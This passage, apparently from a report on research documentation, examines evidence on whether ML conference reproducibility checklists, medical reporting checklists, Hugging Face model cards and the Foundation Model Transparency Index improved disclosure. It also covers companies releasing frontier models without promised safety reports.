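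A slope of 11.74 points a year adds up to almost 59 points from 2019 to 2024. Gemini might have produced some of this rise by misreading the checklist. NeurIPS now includes the checklist in the paper itself, so the answers can end up in the text that Gemini read. This caused at least one error with code, when Gemini took a "yes" on a 2022 checklist as proof that the code had been released and the human reader disagreed. For hardware, though, there were only three papers out of 160 in which Gemini found details that the human readers did not. Misreading on that scale could not explain most of the rise.

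The slopes at ICLR and ICML count against another explanation, that authors everywhere began to describe their hardware because models were getting bigger and computing mattered more. ICLR publishes much of the same kind of work as NeurIPS, so under that explanation it should have changed at the same time. But its slope was only 1.62 up to 2021, a period that includes the first years of the steep rise at NeurIPS. ICML's slope also stayed low until 2022 and rose when ICML introduced its own checklist.

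That timing makes the checklist the best explanation at NeurIPS and probably at ICML. Hardware is also easy to report. Naming a graphics processor takes one sentence and cannot weaken a paper's claims, whereas releasing code takes work and an error bar may show that the result is uncertain. But AAAI and IJCAI also asked about hardware, and their slopes barely changed. Either NeurIPS and ICML asked in a more effective way, or something else affected reporting there.

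### What the slope test could miss

The test's most serious weakness is that it compares only slopes. Suppose the share of papers reporting an item has been rising by two percentage points a year and has reached 40%. A conference introduces a checklist, and the share jumps to 70% at once, then rises by one point a year. Most people would call that a success, but the test would count it as a failure because the share rose more slowly after the jump than before the checklist.

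Something like this may have happened with code at NeurIPS. By the conference's own count, the share of final papers with code jumped to 74.4% in 2019, the first year of both the checklist and the new code policy. Yet in the slope test, code at NeurIPS counts against checklists because its slope fell from 5.04 to 4.91. The conference and Coakley and colleagues probably counted code differently. On Coakley and colleagues' measure, the NeurIPS share rose by about 25 points between 2019 and 2024, which is very unlikely if it started at 74.4%.

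Some items were also nearing 100%. The use of public datasets was growing by 3.48 percentage points a year before 2019 and would have passed 100% by 2024 at that pace, so its growth had to slow whether or not the checklists worked.

Several of the later slopes are based on very few years of data. ICML had a checklist for only two of the years studied, so its "trend" is the difference between 2023 and 2024. ICLR never had a compulsory checklist, but it supplies seven of the 35 comparisons. Excluding ICLR changes little, since 12 of the remaining 28 slopes rose.

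The test also treats the 35 comparisons as independent, although all seven items at a conference come from the same papers. It ignores the size of each change, so the drop in AAAI's slope for code from 4.47 to 4.42 counts as much as the large jump in hardware reporting at NeurIPS.

One conference's checklist may also affect papers at another. Authors often send a paper that one conference has rejected to another, so some papers written with the NeurIPS checklist in mind probably appeared at AAAI before AAAI had its own. Those papers would improve AAAI's record from before its checklist and make the checklist look less effective. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that authors may choose conferences partly by their requirements.

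The seven items do not include error bars or the number of runs, so the results do not show whether checklists improved the reporting of uncertainty.

Most of these faults would hide a real effect, so the result is only weak evidence that checklists do nothing. NeurIPS has the longest record after introducing a checklist, and the slope rose for five of its seven items. The other two, code and public datasets, were already climbing quickly. That pattern would make sense if a checklist mainly helps with items that authors had been neglecting. But if each slope were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more of the seven would rise 23% of the time, and slow items have more room to speed up.

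### The case for a wider movement

Coakley and colleagues think the improvement came from a broader move towards open science, and the dates support them. Papers with both code and public data began to outnumber papers with neither around 2017, two years before the first of these checklists. The share of papers with code was already growing by 4.24 percentage points a year between 2014 and 2018, compared with 5.76 afterwards. Papers with an industry author had documented fewer of the items than purely academic papers, but began to document more of them in 2018.

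Other reforms were under way in these years. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, mention conference tracks on reproducibility, an interest group at the Association for Computing Machinery, and Croissant, a shared format for describing datasets. They still think the field takes the problem too lightly.

The checklists may even have resulted from the trend. A conference can more easily ask for code when many of its authors already release it. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the formal requirements could have come from the same changes that improved the papers.

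The open-science movement is a plausible explanation for the rise in code and data sharing, but it is hard to test. The movement has no starting date and no comparison group, so almost any steady rise would fit. It is also a poor explanation for hardware reporting, which rose only half a point a year across the five conferences before 2019, while code sharing was spreading.

### From better documentation to reproducible results

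Coakley and colleagues also estimated how many papers another team could reproduce. Let $b$ be the share of papers with both code and public data, and $d$ the share with public data only. The estimate is

$$0.86\,b + 0.33\,d$$

In 2014, $b$ was 11% and $d$ was 57%, which gives $0.11 \times 0.86 + 0.57 \times 0.33 \approx 28\%$. In 2024, $b$ was 64% and $d$ was 27%, which gives $0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 64\%$.

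Papers with private data add nothing to the sum, so the calculation in effect treats them as impossible to reproduce. There were many more of them in 2014. Leaving them out would change the two estimates to 42% and 70% and make the improvement noticeably smaller.

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) reported the success rates of 86% (6 of 7 papers) and 33% (5 of 15) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They took the ten most cited empirical papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed unavailable data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

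The six successes include papers that they reproduced only in part. For one, they completed one experiment out of ten. Their results table marks another as a failure, but this is probably a mistake, because every experiment they finished for it matched the original. If that paper did fail, the rate would be 5 out of 7 and the estimate for 2024 would fall from 64% to 55%.

The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, running from 49% to 97% and from 15% to 58%. The estimate for 2024 is 35% with the lowest values for both rates and 78% with the highest. If code made no difference, the chance of a difference this large between the two groups would be about 6% (Fisher's exact test). The best guess for both groups would then be the overall rate of 11 out of 22, and the estimate would go from 34% in 2014 to only 46% in 2024.

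The formula also assumes that the two rates have stayed the same. Few authors released code in 2012, and those who did may have been unusually careful. When most authors release code, the average quality could be lower. Many recent papers test language models that companies keep private, and Gundersen and colleagues warn that such results may be almost impossible to reproduce. The formula would still give such a paper an 86% chance of being reproduced if it provided code and used a public dataset.

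The two rates are fixed, so the estimate can rise only when sharing rises. It therefore provides no separate evidence that conclusions became more reliable.

Gundersen and colleagues' findings also raise doubts about the value of the gain in hardware reporting. They did not find that describing the computing equipment affected whether a paper could be reproduced, but they could not reproduce any of the four papers that didn't explain how the data was divided for training and testing. Four papers give only a hint that reporting data splits matters, but this reporting had been improving at AAAI and IJCAI and began to decline after the conferences introduced their checklists.

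### Better comparisons from medicine

Medical researchers have studied reporting rules for longer. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 clinical trials to compare journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist with journals that did not. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of those differences were significant at the 1% level. For example, trial articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe how researchers hid each patient's upcoming treatment from the people enrolling patients.

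None of the 50 evaluations assigned journals or papers at random, so the improvement may have other causes. For example, journals with careful editors may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish complete reports. The review also counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors. Three of the five reviewers had led the development of CONSORT.

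A general trend could also explain part of the difference over time. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* found that the average completeness of abstracts rose from 38.4% to 45.4% after CONSORT issued a list for abstracts. The later average was almost the same in journals that endorsed CONSORT (45.9%) as in those that didn't (45.4%). Either authors everywhere were improving regardless of the list, or the list influenced them whatever their journal's policy. Comparing journals can't show which explanation is right.

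*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) used a stronger design. In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers. Researchers compared papers from before and after that date and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. They removed journal names and dates before trained assessors read the papers.

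The main test was whether an animal study addressed four items: random assignment, blinding (keeping researchers from knowing which animals had which treatment), the choice of sample size, and excluded animals. The number of papers that addressed all the relevant items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 in the Nature journals, and went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189 in the other journals. A trend across biology would have shown up in both groups, so the new policy is the most likely cause, although something else could have changed at the Nature journals at the same time.

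Much of the gain came from authors admitting that they had not taken a precaution. Such admissions help readers but do not improve the experiment. The share of animal studies that reported using blinding rose from 4% to 22.8%. Among the studies that did not report using it, the share that mentioned blinding at all rose from 1.6% to 55.3%.

Randomisation controls for trends and differences between journals, because both groups of papers come from the same journal in the same months. IICARus, the PLOS ONE trial of the ARRIVE checklist, therefore remains the best evidence on whether simply asking authors to fill in a form improves reporting. Hair and colleagues found an improvement in only one of 38 subitems. The typical paper reported 39.5% of the relevant subitems with the checklist and 36.8% without it. The checklist also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office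 from six days to nine.

In the checklist group, 3 of 332 papers covered all four precautions that the Nature project examined, compared with 5 of 340 in the other group. PLOS ONE asked for the checklist at submission, whereas the Nature journals asked during revision, when authors are closer to acceptance and have more reason to cooperate. The timing may explain the contrasting results, but the two projects also involved different journals and authors, and neither tested the effect of timing.

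IICARus could have missed modest effects because its designers planned for only enough papers to detect a rise from 30% to 50% on a single subitem. The share of papers stating whether researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, but the team looked at this only afterwards and did not test it for significance.

Other gentle methods have done little better. The *Journal of Neurophysiology* tightened its instructions to authors in 2016 and 2018. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 of the journal's papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that several practices were no better or had become worse. In 23% of the papers, a measure of variability was included but not defined. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025)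 reports a randomised trial of writing templates with the reporting items built in. The trial found no reliable evidence that the templates improved reporting.

### A checklist for science that uses machine learning

Biologists, doctors and social scientists now use machine learning in their own research, which the conference checklists don't cover. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for this kind of work, with 32 items in eight sections, agreed by 19 researchers from several disciplines. The items include reporting the uncertainty in results and justifying that the study is free of data leakage. Leakage occurs when a model gains information during training that it should not have, such as details of the test data, which makes its score too high. Kapoor and colleagues report that leakage affects hundreds of published papers across dozens of fields.

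REFORMS goes further than the conference forms by requiring authors to argue that their result is not an artefact of the method. Its website recommends the checklist to authors, referees and journals, but gives no figures on how many have used it or whether their papers improved. The medical trials suggest that publishing the checklist will not be enough to improve papers. A journal that plans to require it could still set up a proper test of its effect when introducing it.

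### A trial for a new standard

The organisers of a new reporting standard can assign the requirement at random before everyone adopts it, which the machine learning conferences did not do. A conference or journal with many submissions could randomly divide papers into three groups. In the first, authors get no form. In the second, they complete the form. In the third, they complete it and somebody also compares the answers with the paper and tells the authors what is missing. The third group matters because IICARus tested only the form. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tried expert checking at BMJ Open, where they randomly assigned 12 of 24 manuscripts to be evaluated by a researcher who knew CONSORT well.

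The organisers would need about 95 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of papers that report a given item. They should assign all papers from the same research team to the same group, because authors who complete the form once may remember it the next time, but assigning papers by team raises the number needed. A short list would help, and *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, the protocol for a randomised trial, uses only the ten most important and poorly reported items.

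The assessors should not know which group a paper belongs to, and they should read it with any completed form removed, as in IICARus. Otherwise, they might mistakenly accept a "yes" on the form as evidence, as Gemini did. The organisers should also publish their scoring rules and main comparison in advance.

A standard for safety evaluations may cover only a dozen reports a year, too few to divide into groups. The organisers could randomise the items instead. With a 30-item standard, each developer would have to address 15 items chosen at random, and the other 15 would be voluntary. Assessors would check each report for all 30. A general trend towards openness should affect both halves equally, so a consistent gap between them would measure the effect of the requirement. The next year, the required and voluntary items would swap.

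This design has its own problems. A developer that addresses one item may then address a related one, so related items should be either all required or all voluntary. Developers might also neglect the voluntary items to save effort, which would make the requirement look more effective than it is. Comparing how the voluntary items were reported before and after the standard would help detect this.

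Either version would show whether a requirement improves reporting. Learning whether it makes conclusions more reliable would require repeating a random sample of the experiments from each group. Detecting a rise in the rate of successful replication from 50% to 70% would take about 90 papers per group. At the 40 hours per paper that Gundersen and colleagues allowed, the two groups would take 7,200 hours, or about four years of work for one person. Forty hours per paper may be too little, since they finished every experiment for only three of their 22 papers. AI agents like the one that checked results for STAI-X 2026 could now do much of the work, as long as people review the failures.

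## Attaching a model card to a released model

A conference can hold back a paper until its authors complete a form, but many models are released without going through a conference. Developers upload these models to a website, and model cards are for the strangers who download the models and build them into products.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model they release. They were reacting to faults discovered only after they had harmed people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. The documentation that came with models, if any, gave buyers little warning of such problems.

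### Nine sections and one central request

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model and when, its version, type and licence |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures chosen, the reasons, and how uncertainty was estimated |
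| Evaluation data | The test data and why the developer chose it |
| Training data | The same for the training data, or a minimum if it is confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

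The central request is in the quantitative analyses, where developers should report performance separately for different groups and conditions. Suppose that a company tests a model that matches faces to identity photos. It gets 956 of 1,000 cases right:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 441 of 450 (98%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 471 of 500 (94%) |
| Men | 245 of 250 (98%) | 240 of 250 (96%) | 485 of 500 (97%) |
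| Everyone | 686 of 700 (98%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 956 of 1,000 (96%) |

A buyer who saw only the overall score would expect about four errors in every hundred cases. When the results are split by sex or by age alone, no group scores below 90%. Splitting them by both shows that the model fails for two in five older women. The overall score stays high because older women make up only 5% of the test. It would still be 93% if the model had failed for every one of them.

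Mitchell and colleagues call such combined results "intersectional", a term they take from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Crenshaw discussed a 1976 lawsuit in which judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired many women and many Black people. But the women hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people hired for its factories were men.

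Splitting the results also makes them less precise. In the invented case, 60% on 50 photos has a standard error of 6.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 600 photos of older women. A developer may therefore have to collect new test data to follow the proposal, and Mitchell and colleagues admitted that suitable datasets were not yet common.

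"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two finished cards as examples, one of them for a model that detects smiles. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, and race and skin type as untested factors. The template includes requests for developers to explain why they did not test a factor that matters, and to state when they considered a risk but could not determine its size. A standard for safety evaluations could copy both requests almost word for word.

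The proposal included no way to check the answers. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they also recommended outside audits.

Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card proposal, had earlier worked with other colleagues to propose a companion document, the datasheet for datasets. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet describing how a component performs under different conditions. A datasheet for a dataset describes what the data contains and how people collected it. In the invented case, a datasheet might show that the training photos included few older women, and the model card would show how that affected the model's performance.

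### How cards became the default

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google, Nvidia and Salesforce adopted model cards for some of their public models. The largest AI developers now also publish long model reports with their major releases.

Most model cards, however, are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. The site displays each model's README, the text file that usually introduces a software project, under the label "Model card". A developer who writes any introduction has therefore published a model card, perhaps without having heard of the proposal.

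Several teams have counted model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used data from October 2022, and *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) used data from June 2023. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) give more recent counts.

| Date | Models on Hugging Face | Share with a card |
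|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 43% |
| June 2023 | 239,422 | 52% |
| 2025 | 1.86 million | 67% |
| September 2026 | 3.03 million | 66% |

The teams did not all identify cards in the same way, so small differences between their results mean little. The share of models with cards has probably risen since 2022, but it is unclear why. In 2022 Hugging Face released a card-writing tool, a guidebook and new templates. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* grouped models by creation month and found no significant rise in the share with cards after these releases. The monthly share almost never passed 60%.

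A technical requirement had a much clearer result. Hugging Face also hosts web applications called Spaces, which will not run without a card because the card file contains their settings. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found cards for 99.5% of Spaces. However, they checked only that the file existed, and a developer can meet the requirement with a few lines of settings and no documentation.

Nearly all popular models have a model card. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

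### What developers left out

Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each of the 32,111 cards from 2022 contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

More than half of the models had no card, so only about 7 in 100 had a limitations section. When developers included an evaluation section, they tended to give scores for the whole test set. Even the cards that looked most complete therefore largely failed to meet the 2018 proposal's central request.

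Software apparently wrote most of the environmental sections. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 (84.8%) contained text that matched the templates of two automatic model-building tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain. Without those, only 97 cards, or 0.3% of all cards, had an environmental section.

In a smaller audit, Bhat and colleagues checked the content of 132 documents by hand, using 22 yes-or-no questions based on the proposal. Eighteen of the 22 kinds of information each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% described situations in which people should not use the model, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% supported that discussion with measurements.

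The sample included 50 cards from Hugging Face and 30 ordinary README files from the code-sharing site GitHub that did not mention model cards. On average, the two groups covered about the same amount. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, were more complete. Those developers may already have cared more about documentation. But the comparison suggests that Hugging Face led many more people to use the name "model card" than to adopt the practice.

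A model card can include a section on a topic and still give little information about it. The ethics section of one Salesforce card said only that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in pictures, was far more useful. It warned that the model might perform poorly on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark lighting. A buyer can check whether those conditions are likely where the camera will be installed.

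Dataset documentation has similar gaps. Kapitsaki analyzed 11,682 popular dataset cards on Hugging Face and found that 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations (cited in Mojica-Hanke and colleagues).

### Why later audits disagree

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reported much better figures from 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias.

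These rates do not show that cards improved after 2022. Mamirov and colleagues counted a topic as present even if the card mentioned it only superficially, so one sentence warning of possible bias would be enough, while Liang and colleagues looked for sections. Liang and colleagues also included every card on the platform, many of them for models that hardly anyone used, while the later sample was small and deliberately covered a wide range of model types. Mamirov and colleagues found that cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely covered them in depth.

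The older figures may also be somewhat too low, because a keyword search can easily miss a section with an unusual name. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their 100 cards, including 97 for information about how to use the model.

Two audits from 2026 also produced very different numbers. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related words and counted 75.2% as having safety-specific fields. But they complain that developers often give only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and don't describe any test or observed failure.

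In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to extract documentation into standard fields for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The software found documentation of technical limitations for 16.7% of the models, of a safety risk assessment for 9.8%, and of energy use for only 19 models. It found a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of these (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text.

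Some of these figures probably reflect the software's failures. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Bhat and colleagues found such statements in more than half of their documents. The 16.7% for limitations is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the two audits used different methods on different sets of models, so they cannot establish a trend.

### Adding fuller cards to 42 models

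Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

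For comparison they used 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. If $T$ is average downloads for the models with new cards and $C$ is the same for the comparison models, both as a percentage of their earlier level, the estimated effect is

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected all models, such as a quiet week on the site. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison group, so the estimated effect was almost zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the comparison group.

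Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not convincing, because the second batch went up only a week later and its three weeks also included the holiday. With 16 models in that batch, a surge in a few could have produced much of the rise. The results are too inconsistent to show that cards increase downloads. More downloads also wouldn't show that people were choosing suitable models, since a good limitations section should persuade some readers to choose a different one.

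Popular models seem to come with better instructions, but among the most popular, more downloads are not associated with more information about risks. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to code and papers. Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500 models and found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of governance-related words in a card. Both findings are correlations, and developers may write longer cards because a model is already popular.

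### Prompting authors and filling in sections for them

Bhat and colleagues thought that developers treated documentation as an afterthought, so they built DocML, a tool that prompts developers while they work. It adds a panel beside a data scientist's coding notebook. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the relevant code and warns data scientists about empty sections before they export the card.

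The test of the tool had 16 participants, eight who used it and eight who did not. All had heard about the model card proposal before they started. Each person worked on an incomplete card in two tasks of about 20 minutes. Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as a feature, and none of the others did. If the tool had no effect and the same three people would have added this anyway, chance alone would have put all three in the tool group 10% of the time.

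The tool did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three contradictions between the card and the code, so each group had 24 chances to correct one. People with the tool corrected nine, and people without it corrected ten. This suggests that prompts may help authors remember a neglected topic, but that accuracy needs a separate check. An hour in a laboratory also can't show whether people would start ignoring the prompts after a few months.

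Software for producing model cards doesn't help if developers never install it. Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub for projects using the Model Card Toolkit, a free library for this purpose, and found one. AutoNLP and AutoTrain had far more influence on environmental reporting because they wrote that section of the card automatically. This works for information the software already has, such as training settings or an estimate of emissions, but not for the results of a test that nobody ran.

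Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that platforms provide templates and automatically check for missing documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires. Only 0.033% of the cards they collected mention the Act. A program could reliably flag an empty section, but deciding whether "may produce biased output" adequately describes a model's limitations is much harder.

### Why the weaknesses stay off the cards

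The model card did very well on the first two levels of success, since the template exists and millions of files carry the name. But the name is weak evidence that developers even claim to follow the template, because Hugging Face applies it to whatever they wrote. At the third level, audits find that cards contain plenty of information about training but much less about limits, evaluation and differences between groups. No study has measured the fourth level, which is whether people with fuller cards make fewer bad choices of model.

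The likely readers of model cards explain part of this pattern. Mitchell and colleagues hoped to reach developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. On Hugging Face, the typical reader is a developer who needs installation steps and training details to run or adapt the model. Someone wrongly rejected by a face recognition system will probably never learn which model it used, let alone read its card.

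Automatic filling explains the environmental sections well, but it can't fully explain the others. Developers usually have evaluation scores on their computers too, yet only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section.

Admitting a weakness can also put users off, and competitors who admit none avoid that loss. This would explain why developers prefer general disclaimers, which offer some protection against blame without revealing a specific fault. In 2022, 89.2% of the limitations sections in the top 100 cards contained a disclaimer. But developers of the most popular models included limitations sections more than twice as often as developers in general, when they should have included them least often if fear of losing users were the main reason for leaving them out.

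Lack of time and interest better explains the poor documentation of the many little-used models. Someone uploading an experiment has little reason to spend 40 minutes documenting it. Among the most popular models, the developer's house style seems to matter more. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same company resembled one another, and that Meta's and Google's used many safety-related words while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Someone setting a standard for a few large developers may therefore get further by changing each company's internal template than by appealing to individual authors.

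### The case for a thin card

Defenders of the format can reply that even a nearly empty card gives readers a place to look for information. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, designed Hugging Face's template for dataset cards and filled its blank sections with the words "More Information Needed" to encourage authors and other users to complete them later. A card is also easier to update than a published paper when people discover new problems.

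People other than the developer sometimes write the missing cards. Bhat and colleagues found at least four model cards that Hugging Face staff had written on behalf of the models' creators, and Liang and colleagues added 42 more. But at 40 minutes each, writing cards for the million or so models that lacked one in 2026 would take about 680,000 hours. An AI system could draft them much faster, but it would have no information about weaknesses that the developer had never tested for or disclosed.

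The trend in 2022 was also discouraging. Liang and colleagues found that the training and environmental sections were becoming more common, while the share of cards with each of the other sections was falling. Researchers could test the defenders' argument directly by returning to the same cards a year later and counting how many placeholders had been replaced. Until someone does that, auditors should count a placeholder as a blank. McMillan-Major and colleagues themselves warned that out-of-date documentation can mislead people, and that authors might document a known harm to justify work that causes it.

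## Ranking companies by what they disclose

A company such as OpenAI or Google trains, tests, reports on and sells its own major models. No reviewer can block the report, and the company can sell a model without publishing a report at all. Unlike most academics, it also has reasons to withhold information, because competitors read its reports and a harmed customer could quote an admitted risk in court. Some governments have begun to require disclosure, but for most of this period outsiders could press for it only through publicity. Several groups therefore score and publicly rank companies on what they disclose.

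### From a short card to a long report

The original proposal for model cards recommended one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 model reports from 2025 and 2026, lists the report for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* links this growth to the greater demands on model cards. They now come out with the model and have to explain the release to regulators, journalists, researchers and customers, while the company keeps much of how it built the system private.

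Longer reports can still leave out details that shorter ones included. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data and had overstated how far outsiders could verify its claims. The reviewers considered many of their concerns common to the whole industry.

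### Reports that came late or not at all

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, but without a model report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit. Google later published a short model card, which Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, criticised as meagre. By then Google was making the model widely available to American college students.

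According to Fortune, Google explained that it publishes a fuller safety report "once per model family". In May it said that it would release the detailed version when the final model was fully available, because customers were still using a preview. The longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the launch. In August, Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Bankson worried that, with one report per family, Google might no longer publish separate results for versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

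xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no published safety report at all. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had joined other companies in promising to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of risk assessments. The company did not answer questions from Fortune (2025) about whether a report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had done no safety testing. He may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could tell unpublished tests from tests that never happened.

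OpenAI has sometimes published a report for one version of a model and not for another. In April 2025 it said that GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking but published a report only for Thinking. The reason given for GPT-4.1 would not apply to Pro. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks that matter to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI had also released its earlier Pro models this way, starting with o3-pro. Its authors knew of no safety tests on Pro, though OpenAI could have run some privately.

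In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments but had not published them for its Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the missing assessments included one for "loss of control" dangers. If the group is right, a company can publish 28,000 words about a model and still omit an assessment it promised.

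A standard for safety evaluations therefore has to define which releases need a report and when it is due. "At release" is too vague if a company can call three months of public use a preview. The definition should also cover more powerful versions of a model released under the same name.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-documented ranking covers developers of foundation models, large general-purpose models that others build on. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the third edition as current, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

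Each company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern the resources that went into the model, such as training data and computing. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its evaluations, and 36 concern how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the scoring in these steps:

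1. The team asks each company for a report that addresses every indicator. If an important company declines, the team compiles a report from public sources. In 2025 an AI agent helped with the search.
2. Two people score each indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores and settled the others by discussion.
3. The company gets its draft scores and has a week to make a first reply. It can correct mistakes or disclose more. Companies clarified or changed their answers on 18.9 indicators on average, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.
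4. The team publishes the reports, the scores and the totals.

A company earns a point for disclosing information, whatever the information shows. IBM earned the point for risk evaluation by listing its model's safety scores for seven kinds of harm. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, but worse scores would have earned the same point.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
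| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |
| xAI | 14 | Not scored in 2024 |

### Why the average rose and then fell

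The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025, which the paper's summary gives as 40. The team changed its method in both 2024 and 2025, so these averages are not reliable evidence of a year of progress followed by a collapse.

In 2023 the team scored only what it could find in public. In 2024 it asked companies to write their own reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This accounts for much of the 21-point rise. Anyone can now read that information, but companies released it because the team asked them 100 specific questions, so it doesn't show that they had begun to write fuller model reports.

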